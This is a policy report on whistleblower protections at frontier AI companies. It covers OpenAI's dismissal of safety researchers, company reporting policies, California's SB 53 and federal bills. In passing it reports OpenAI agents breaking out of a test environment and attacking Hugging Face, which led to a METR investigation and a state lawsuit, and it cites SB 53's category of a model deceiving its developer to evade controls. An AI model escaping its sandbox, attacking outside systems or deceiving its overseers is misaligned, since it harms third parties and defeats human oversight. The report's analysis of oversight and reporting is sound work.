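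These accounts all draw on one *Wall Street Journal* report, and the public evidence does not show which side is right. The timing fits retaliation, but it also fits a genuine complaint that happened to arrive during a policy dispute. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages staff from reporting, because almost no one could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, at the start of October 2026. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites 'significant breach of trust'* (The Indian Express, 2026) collects the accounts they have since given. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the evaluation organisation, while METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him orally that it dismissed him because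 of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents are thinking.

Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking intellectual property. The researchers' open letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

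OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". In its full statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. There is some evidence that it tolerated criticism. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes a September post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Three weeks later he had lost his job, which either undermines that evidence or suggests that OpenAI had another reason for dismissing him.

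As far as public accounts show, the dispute did not involve biology. But a developer that holds hazardous biological results needs rules against sharing them without authorisation, and the power to dismiss people who break those rules. If Balesni's account is accurate, an employee can remove sensitive details and still not know whether the rest is safe to share. Staff who cannot tell what they are allowed to share may stop talking to outside evaluators altogether, including those who assess biological risk.

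### What the companies' policies provide

OpenAI published a three-page whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the row over its agreements, and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, agents and the extended workforce, which includes contractors. It treats "AI safety concerns" separately from misconduct and defines them as good-faith concerns that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Examples include inadequate safeguards against misuse and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. So a scientist worried about biological uplift would not have to show that the company had broken the law.

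OpenAI encourages staff to discuss such concerns during normal work. They can also go at any time to the Compliance team or use an anonymous reporting line, which Compliance manages and can use to ask the person reporting further questions. Compliance then consults subject experts and may refer the matter to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Staff may instead report to outside authorities, including the California Attorney General, without telling OpenAI first.

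OpenAI says its internal review of AI safety concerns checks whether the right people are making a decision with enough information, and is not a formal investigation. If an evaluator reports that a model gives novices dangerous help with biology, but the responsible managers have seen the same results and decided that the model is below the threshold, Compliance could close the matter without judging who is right. The policy sets targets of two working days to acknowledge a report and 30 days to give an update, but lists both under misconduct. For AI safety concerns, OpenAI promises to follow up and to tell the employee when the review has ended.

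AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI judges that OpenAI wholly or partly adopted 8 of its 13 recommendations, and praises the company for opening the anonymous line to all staff, not just those covered by SB 53. It also found no right of appeal, no clear evidence that Compliance is independent of executives, and nothing that makes the ban on retaliation legally binding beyond existing statutes. It advises staff with serious concerns to see an independent lawyer before reporting internally.

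AIWI supports this advice by citing Kohn and colleagues, who found that over 90% of the employees in federal retaliation cases against companies had reported internally. But most people complain to their employer first, so internal reporters would make up most of these cases even if internal and external reporting were equally risky.

Anthropic has published less. In November 2025 it said in a survey of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that it had a policy but had not made it public. According to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic had publicly described three channels for safety concerns, with confidentiality protections. In December it published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that contains its biological thresholds. AIWI could not tell at the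 time how far the policy covers research partners and the extended workforce. This gap matters for Anthropic because outside contractors had access to models with their biological filters off.

As of late January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published a whistleblowing policy, and none appears to have done so since. Their staff may have good channels that outsiders cannot see. SB 53 has required large frontier developers to run an internal process for anonymous reports since the start of 2026.

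| Company | Whistleblowing policy made public | Who may use it | Who receives reports | Anonymous reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Employees, interns, agents, extended workforce | Managers, Compliance, or a line run by Compliance | Yes |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Employees; coverage of contractors unclear in December 2025 | Three internal channels | Confidentiality promised; details of anonymity not confirmed |
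| Google DeepMind | None known | Not public | Senior leaders, through internal channels | Not public |
| Meta | None known | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| xAI | None known; told the Future of Life Institute that it has a private policy | Not public | Not public | Not public |

OpenAI's policy is the only one of these that outsiders can read in full, and its main text has no instructions on handling hazardous technical content. OpenAI promises to share reports only with a small number of people who need to know. The policy treats media leaks as misconduct, along with taking documents outside OpenAI's systems unless the law protects doing so. These rules would keep some dangerous material inside the company, but they exist to protect all confidential information. The policy does not tell an evaluator reporting a biological result whether to attach the transcripts, or whether the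 person opening the report has any biosecurity training.

### Whether staff know and trust the channels

No published survey appears to show how many AI company staff know about or trust their employer's channels. AIWI's 2025 campaign post, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, draws on interviews with insiders who did not know about or did not trust the internal systems. People who agree to speak to a whistleblower charity probably have more complaints than their colleagues, so the interviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

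AIWI has since designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. It asks about awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up and channels for disclosure. The organisers do not record who answers, and plan to screen out impostors with questions only insiders should be able to answer. AIWI intends to publish a report but does not plan to compare companies, so the results may not show whether OpenAI's published policy has earned more trust than its rivals' private ones.

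Figures for American workers in general give a rough baseline. *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 people commissioned by Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. A third said that fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting misconduct, and more than 40% did not know about government whistleblower programmes. AI researchers might be bolder because they are better paid and can often find another job. But they also have more equity to lose, and may be able to do the same work at only a few frontier companies.

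### When an internal channel fails

Employees who get nowhere inside a company often turn to journalists. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a pattern in which safety teams lose support and some of their members then speak to the press or publish an open letter. AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. It found that these disclosures were, if anything, more specific about operations than those of the six named whistleblowers.

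Press coverage can work when a company denies the facts. In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. According to a letter from US lawmakers Warren and Trahan to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Microsoft denied the test until a former OpenAI employee's report and press scrutiny made it change its account.

When a journalist tries to verify a story about biological risk, dangerous material can spread. An editor will want evidence, so the employee may hand over transcripts, which the newsroom may send to outside experts and lawyers. Each of them then holds a copy, and no shared rule governs what they store or publish. Responsible newspapers withhold dangerous details, but another outlet might not, and an employee who posts the material online has no editor.

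Once internal reporting has failed, the law does little to steer an employee towards safer recipients. According to the appendix to OpenAI's policy, EU law may protect a public disclosure if the company or an authority received a report and did not take appropriate action in time. The appendix mentions no condition about hazardous content. In California and New York, the main whistleblower provisions do not list journalists as recipients, so an employee who goes to the press has a strong reason to do so secretly. A secret source cannot ask the company's biosecurity staff which parts of a document are dangerous, and may not have the training to judge that alone.

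## Whom does California's SB 53 protect, and for reporting what?

Since 1 January 2026, California has had a whistleblower law specifically for some employees of the largest AI developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains two interdependent sets of rules. The rules in the Business and Professions Code set out what developers must publish and report to the state. Sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code forbid developers to silence or punish certain employees who report a danger or a breach of the publishing rules.

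### Which companies and which employees

The whistleblower rules apply to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can cross the threshold by continuing to train an existing model. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

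In January 2026 LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI large. Anthropic, Google and Meta have probably crossed the computing threshold by now too, though this is partly inference, because developers rarely publish their computing totals and the state does not appear to publish a list. All three earned far more than $500 million in 2025, so they would also count as large. xAI may be large as well, because the Act counts the revenue of companies under common control, and Elon Musk controls both SpaceX and xAI.

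*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions. One point it must consider is whether outsiders could check that a company meets them.

Within these companies, the fullest protection goes to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Labor Code lists four such incidents:

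- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their theft or alteration, that leads to death, injury or loss of property
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

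A scientist who runs biological evaluations should qualify, because she assesses the chance of an attack carried out with a model's help, which would be harm from a catastrophic risk. Other jobs are less clear. LawAI points out that anyone who works on information security is in some sense addressing the risk of stolen weights, so a broad reading could include a large share of a company's staff. A narrow reading would include only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks the wording favours the broad reading but expects that a court may have to decide.

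The definition does not mention former employees, whom New York's law expressly includes. It also covers only people whose employment California law governs, so a Google DeepMind scientist in London would have to rely on British law.

### Danger reports and violation reports

Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who discloses information to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. She must have reasonable cause to believe the information shows either that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk (a danger report), or that the developer has broken SB 53's publishing and reporting rules (a violation report).

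Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises SB 53 for not specifying which Attorney General it means or whether a member of Congress is a federal authority. The Attorney General question hardly matters, since the US Attorney General is a federal authority anyway, but the status of members of Congress could matter a great deal to an employee who calls a senator's office. The list of protected recipients also omits outside evaluation organisations, so the law would not in itself have protected what Tomek Korbak told METR before OpenAI dismissed him. Warnings he gave his own managers might qualify if they concerned a risk that fits the law's definition.

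A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Under section 1107.2, a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

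SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a foreseeable risk that a model will help someone build a weapon, even if nobody has tried. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, was too pessimistic in reporting that employees are protected only if harm has already occurred or if they predict a catastrophe from a rogue AI. Three of the law's four critical safety incidents do require harm, but that list only determines who is a covered employee. The dangers an employee may report are set by the definition of catastrophic risk.

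A report that a developer violated SB 53 doesn't require an estimate of casualties. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

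Section 1102.5, the general whistleblower law, protects any employee who reports a violation of any statute to a government agency, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for staff who are not covered employees. A salesperson or programmer is therefore protected when reporting to an agency that the company misled the public about biological risk, but only covered employees are protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. LawAI considers it an important advance that any employee can report such deception, since before 2026 a company could mislead the public about its safety tests without necessarily breaking any rule that an employee could name.

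### Contracts, notices and the internal channel

A frontier developer may not make or enforce a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making either kind of report to the listed recipients. It also may not use a contract to prevent her from making disclosures that section 1102.5 protects. Section 1107.1 lacks the trade-secret exemption in section 1102.5, so a developer would probably find it harder to invoke trade secrecy against a covered employee who took test results to the Attorney General than against a programmer who relied on the older law.

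These rules would not have stopped OpenAI's 2024 agreements from barring public criticism, because neither the press nor the public is a permitted recipient of disclosures. The Public Press notes that SB 53 does not address companies taking back vested equity. Threatening to take back an employee's equity for reporting to the Attorney General would probably be unlawful retaliation, but threatening to do so for a newspaper interview might not be.

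Covered employees may make both kinds of report through the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which the state originally set up for reports of illegality. The developer must tell them about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work and sending equivalent notices to new and remote staff, or by sending each covered employee a written notice every year and having her acknowledge it. The company therefore has to decide who is covered. A scientist who never receives a notice might wrongly conclude that she has no protection, but a court could disagree with the company about whether her job is covered.

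Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. OpenAI's policy does not promise monthly updates for AI safety concerns, but SB 53 entitles a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk to receive them.

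LawAI worries that the Act does not define "reasonable". A company could put its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, in charge of the process. The Act also does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify who wrote an anonymous report, and few people could have written it if only covered employees can use the channel.

The internal process also uses a lower standard of belief than the ban on retaliation. An employee can use the process if she believes in good faith that her information indicates a danger or a violation. To be protected from retaliation, she needs reasonable cause, so there must also be facts that would lead a reasonable person in her position to the same belief. An employee who honestly believes an alarming rumour about a model's test results, but has no good evidence for it, could use the anonymous channel. If her manager discovered her identity and dismissed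 her, however, she might have no claim under SB 53. An evaluator who has the test records is in a much stronger position.

### If the employer retaliates

An employee who sues must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal or other punishment. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. (The Act says the employee must show that an activity "proscribed" by the section was a contributing factor, but the Legislature presumably meant protected activity, which an earlier Senate Judiciary Committee analysis referred to.) This would help employees in disputes like those at OpenAI, where the company and the people it dismissed give different reasons for the dismissals. If a dismissed person showed that a protected report contributed, the company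 could not win just by arguing that another reason was equally plausible.

She can also ask a court for a temporary order before the case is decided, and the court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. In deciding whether an order is just, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. A verdict can take years, as Becky McClain's did, so an early order could help her more than eventual damages, particularly if her visa depends on her job. The company may still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

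Lawyers disagree about whether employees can recover damages under SB 53. The legal blog Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes relief as limited to injunctions and attorney's fees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, written for employers, warns that employees can also pursue damages. Luskin notes that the Act does not spell out back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, as whistleblower laws typically do. Section 1107.1 mentions only injunctions and fees, but makes its remedies cumulative with those under California's other laws. Luskin also points to the long-standing right in California to sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. An employee could probably recover damages by combining these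 remedies, but she would have to litigate the point, and SB 53 does not void agreements that send such disputes to private arbitration.

The statutory penalty for retaliation remains capped at $10,000 per violation. LawAI calls this meagre next to the $1 million maximum for a large developer that breaks the publishing rules, and it would hardly deter a company with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit would harm the company more, especially if it had to hand over internal test records.

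### An evaluator's case

Suppose Ruth, an evaluator, works in San Francisco for a large frontier developer. She and several outside specialists find that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. The company has not released the model, but hundreds of its staff use it. In its latest public risk report, the company claims that none of its models adds much to what a textbook offers. Ruth takes her results to the California Attorney General, and the company fires her.

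She should count as a covered employee, because measuring what a model can do is a large part of assessing whether it could cause harm. The company might still argue that she only measures capabilities while managers assess the risk. The Attorney General should qualify as a recipient, since the law lists that office.

For her danger report, the finding of expert-level help matches the statute's wording, whether or not the model has crossed the company's own threshold. She needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but she doesn't have to show that an attack is likely to kill a particular number of people. This standard is fairly easy to meet if the weapon uses an agent that spreads between people, and much harder if it would endanger only those directly exposed in a small space. A single release that infected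 people in several cities would presumably count as one incident.

The exclusion for public information could be a more serious obstacle. If her volunteers had done just as well with a search engine, the company could argue that the model only repeated publicly accessible information. She could reply that finding a user's mistakes and explaining how to correct them is not providing information in "a substantially similar form" to scattered papers. No court appears to have ruled on this. A comparison group that used only the internet, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, would give her the best evidence.

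The company's best argument may be that the model is unreleased, so no dangerous person can reach it. But the definition covers storage and use as well as deployment, so Ruth could point to the staff and contractors who have access, or to the risk of theft. Anthropic's lapse with its biological filters would make her concern look reasonable, though it happened at a different company.

Her violation report is simpler because she has read the company's public statement and seen results that contradict it. The company may argue that its managers honestly considered her sample too small, and if that was reasonable, the company broke no rule. She is still protected if she had reasonable cause to believe that the statement was misleading. She would do well to make both reports at once, so that a court that rejected one would still have to consider the other.

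The results change if one fact about her case changes:

| Changed fact | Danger report | Violation report |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth is a programmer who saw the results in a shared folder | Not protected | Protected by section 1102.5 |
| The company's risk report describes her results accurately | Probably protected | No misleading statement to report |
| The worst plausible attack would harm 40 people | Not protected | Doubtful, since the statement may not concern a catastrophic risk |
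| The model could help many separate attackers, each of whom harms a few people | Probably not protected | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Volunteers with a search engine did equally well | Probably not protected | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| The company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train this model | Probably protected | Doubtful, since the rule on statements covers frontier models |
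| The danger comes only from a federal agency's lawful use of the model | Not protected | Doubtful |
| She sends the results to a newspaper instead | Not protected | Not protected |

The row about the smaller model reflects a difference in how the two codes define catastrophic risk. The Labor Code's definition covers any foundation model, while the Business and Professions Code's refers to frontier models. A covered employee can therefore report that a smaller model is dangerous if her employer has also trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

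Ruth would have a stronger claim to protection in several of the doubtful cases if the company had misdescribed its own procedures. A large developer may not make misleading statements about its compliance with its published framework, regardless of how many people a model could harm. If the framework required a test and the company falsely claimed to have run it, Ruth could report the false claim.

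Together, these two changes can leave a programmer who learns that a model is dangerous with nothing to report under SB 53. If the company has described the danger accurately and followed its framework, there is no violation, and only covered employees may report the danger itself. LawAI also criticises the thresholds, noting that New York protects reports of significant harm to even one person. It worries that people will stay silent because the size of a novel risk is so hard to calculate. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which supported an early draft, told the Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball". The reasonable cause standard makes this less of a problem than she suggests, but it may do little to reassure a scientist deciding whether to risk her job.

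### Contractors and outside evaluators

Someone at an independent evaluation company might know as much about a model as the developer's own employees do, but have far less protection. LawAI finds no protection in SB 53 for evaluation providers that make reports or cooperate with a government investigation. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, add that a non-disclosure agreement can stop such a company from going to a regulator or even raising a concern with the developer's board.

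Some individual contractors might still qualify. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full time for one developer over a long period could argue that she is an employee. Greenberg Traurig advises developers to check their contractors' practices because California defines employees broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers. These arguments would help a contractor who works alongside the developer's staff more than a biologist hired for a week of testing.

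An evaluator employed by an outside firm could also try to use section 1102.5 against that firm if it retaliated. The section protects reports of legal violations, and its wording does not clearly require that the violations be her employer's. It would not help if the developer responded by ending its contract with the firm.

A newer law, AB 1405, fills part of the gap. It was enacted in September 2026 and requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Registered auditors may not prevent their employees from blowing the whistle or retaliate against those who do. However, the ban applies to the auditor, so it doesn't stop a developer from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against the auditing company. The law also leaves open what happens to evaluators whose work falls outside its definition of an audit.

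Anyone, including contractors, may use the Office of Emergency Services' portal, which is linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But the Act provides for public reports of critical safety incidents, and a dangerous test result is not yet an incident. The office must review developers' incident reports but is not required to review those from the public. Using the portal gives a contractor no new protection from retaliation.

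### How the protections narrowed

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2025 draft describes protection for all employees of a developer. By July, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill also barred developers from using contracts to stop outside organisations that assess catastrophic risk, or those organisations' employees, from giving information to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer. That provision would have protected an outside evaluator in almost exactly Ruth's position.

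Amendments made between 2 and 5 September replaced dozens of lines and introduced the narrower definition of a covered employee, according to the Public Press. The protections for evaluation organisations were also removed late in the process. The July draft required an employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk. The final version requires a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, which gives an employer one more element to dispute. The July draft also counted harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so it might have covered a series of small attacks by the same group.

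Although other changes reduced protection, one expanded it. The March and July drafts set the threshold at more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, and the final version lowered it to more than 50. This may make little practical difference for a biological weapon, since an employee who can reasonably foresee 60 victims can often foresee 200.

The Public Press could not establish who had asked for the September changes. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details, and his staff declined to name the people involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a co-sponsor of the bill, explained the narrower scope by saying that AI companies were worried about bad publicity and exposure of trade secrets, and that the more people are protected, the more of them might use that protection unfairly.

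LawAI offers a better defence of the narrow scope, which it criticises elsewhere. People whose jobs cover critical safety incidents are probably the best placed to judge the risks, so limiting danger reports to them should produce better-informed reports. A marketing employee who misreads a benchmark could waste investigators' time, and Curveball's case shows how much damage a detailed but false account can do. But this argument supports basing protection on what people know, whereas SB 53 bases it on employment status. An outside virologist who spent two days with the model may understand its dangers better than any employee, and she has no clear protection. The working group that California's governor set up to advise on AI policy had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees.

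The Public Press also compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and found that those laws protect employees and contractors who report any safety hazard. Wiener told the outlet that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect reports of unsafe practices that may not be illegal, but New York law had protected such reports in every industry since 2022.

### What the Attorney General can do when no law was broken

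If Ruth reports a misleading statement, the California Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer that made the same statement would also violate the Act, but the penalty provision applies only to large ones. If she reports only a danger, SB 53 gives the Attorney General no power to order the company to change a model or delay its release. LawAI concludes that the office has no clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation. The office can pass the report to the Legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, but LawAI knows of no federal authority with established jurisdiction over these risks.

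The Attorney General's other powers matter more here. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not think the attack met SB 53's reporting threshold. The California Attorney General's Office nevertheless announced, in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), that it had subpoenaed OpenAI for more information about cybersecurity incidents and risks. A subpoena like this could be the most useful response to a report of biological danger, because officials could get the test records from the company and the employee would not have to copy them.

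On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its testing, created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. A public nuisance is, roughly, conduct that unreasonably endangers the community, even if it breaks no specific safety rule. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has worked to understand and address its models' misbehaviour.

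If the court accepts that unsafe testing can be a public nuisance, the Attorney General could act on a report of danger even if the company had complied with SB 53. A biological case would still be harder, because OpenAI's models attacked a real company, while Ruth's model has so far only answered questions in a test. The state would have to persuade a judge that keeping or using such a model already endangers the public, and a company with strong security would have a good argument that it doesn't.

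The office also needs people who can understand a biological report. Ganz and Koch say it has announced plans to hire an AI expert, but expertise in AI would not be enough to judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen was correct. They cite a survey by AIWI, which Koch leads, in which every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not say how many people answered.

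### The law's first year

As of late November 2026, no employee appears to have publicly brought a retaliation case under section 1107.1, and the Attorney General has not announced a penalty under SB 53. Employees may still have made reports that are not publicly known, because the Act exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. From January 2027 the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports the office has reviewed. Even a count of zero would be informative, although it could mean that staff had nothing to report, were too afraid to report it or did not know they could.

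California's public appeals for information have concentrated on cybersecurity. When it announced the subpoena, the Attorney General's office asked anyone who knew of similar cybersecurity incidents or risks to come forward, but did not mention biology or the protections in SB 53. New York's Attorney General issued a broader alert encouraging workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*.

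Further legislation may follow. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that on 18 November California published recommendations that include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. Mandatory safety standards would strengthen the existing whistleblower law. If they required a company to act on a dangerous biological result, failing to act would be a violation, and any employee who knew about it could report it under section 1102.5.

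## What would the federal bills add, and could they weaken the California law?

SB 53 protects Ruth, the evaluator in the example above, only if her job, her employer and the size of the danger all fit the Act's definitions. Federal legislation could loosen those conditions and extend protection beyond California. It could also override parts of the state law she relies on.

Members of Congress have made three relevant proposals. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect insiders in every state. A 2026 discussion draft called the Great American AI Act combined similar protections with a ban on some state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would also override some state laws but does not protect whistleblowers.

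### Who and what the AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill defines a "covered individual" as any current or former employee or independent contractor, whatever the person's job, and an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for work. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would apply to a ten-person start-up as well as to OpenAI.

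The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means. A violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

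The security provision would protect someone who reports that a thief could copy the weights of a biologically dangerous model. It might not cover other kinds of unauthorised access. The contractors who obtained an Anthropic access key in early 2026 could use the models but did not possess them, so a court would have to decide whether they had "acquired" the technology. The contractors who used Anthropic's models while the biological filters were off had permission to use them, so a report about the missing filters would have to rely on the danger provision.

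Under the bill, an employee may report outside the company to the US Attorney General, an appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. This would settle the doubt about members of Congress that Luskin raised over SB 53. She may also report inside the company to a supervisor or to anyone she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or act. The bill also protects people who testify or help in a government investigation. It doesn't list journalists or outside evaluation organisations, so it would not have covered what Tomek Korbak told METR.

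As under SB 53, an employee can be protected even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable. But the bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so an employee who broke another law to obtain or share her evidence could lose its protection.

### From the Labor Department to court

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. The bill would use the existing procedure for aviation whistleblowers in section 42121(b) of title 49 of the United States Code. The burden of proof would be the same as under SB 53.

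If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the whistleblower has not delayed the case in bad faith, she may sue in federal district court, where either side can have the case tried by a jury. Although six months is short for a retaliation case, it is a long wait for a foreign employee whose visa depends on the job.

The bill's time limits for suing are confusing. It bars a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the employee knew or should have known the relevant facts, and in any event after ten years. Read literally, the earlier of the six-year and three-year limits applies, but then the ten-year limit would never matter. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis that AIWI published in July, assume that the later limit applies. An employee who knows on the day of her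 dismissal why she was dismissed would have three years to sue on the literal reading and six on their reading.

The 90-day deadline for filing a complaint with the Labor Department may matter more than the six-year limit. It comes from the aviation procedure, and the bill does not set a different period. Employees must file that complaint before they can sue, so someone who relied on the six-year limit could miss the earlier deadline and lose that right.

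An employee who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include her legal costs. An evaluator earning $300,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would receive $900,000 before interest and damages. Under the bill, no contract, including an agreement to take disputes to private arbitration first, could waive these rights.

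### The phrase "failure to appropriately respond"

AIWI's main objection is to the danger provision. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal workers, protects a report of a substantial and specific danger whether or not anyone has responded to it, and courts have interpreted that standard for decades. Gitau and colleagues argue that the bill's extra phrase has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. An employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and the bill does not define an appropriate response. An employer could point to any measure it had taken, however cosmetic, and claim that the employee had no protection. Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the phrase.

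The double burden is lighter than this suggests because the bill protects a report about conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is an AI violation. She would not have to prove that the company's response was inadequate. If a reasonable person with her knowledge would have considered the company's measures cosmetic, those measures should not defeat her claim. She would still have one more point to argue than a federal worker, and she could not know in advance how a court would approach it.

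The phrase also has some merit. AI developers look for dangerous capabilities on purpose, and a test that finds one may show that the company's precautions are working. Under AIWI's wording, an employee could report such a result to a regulator as a danger and gain full protection, even if the company had already published the result and she thought it had handled the matter well. The existing wording limits protection to people with a complaint about what the company did or failed to do. It also gives the company a reason to fix problems quickly and gives staff a reason to tell the company first.

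But the bill applies the same definition to internal reports. Suppose Ruth tells her manager about an alarming result an hour after finding it. The company has not yet failed to respond, because it has had no time to. If the manager fired her that afternoon, the company could argue that she had reported a danger but no violation. A court might stretch the wording to protect her report, since the company itself should want such warnings. Congress could avoid the question by keeping the condition only for outside reports.

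Even with the phrase "substantial and specific," the federal danger standard is broader than California's. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read that phrase to require a catastrophic danger, whereas SB 53 requires one.

### Ruth's case under the federal bill

Ruth would qualify as an employee without having to show that she assesses critical safety incidents. So would the programmer who saw her results in a shared folder and any outside specialist the company paid directly as a contractor.

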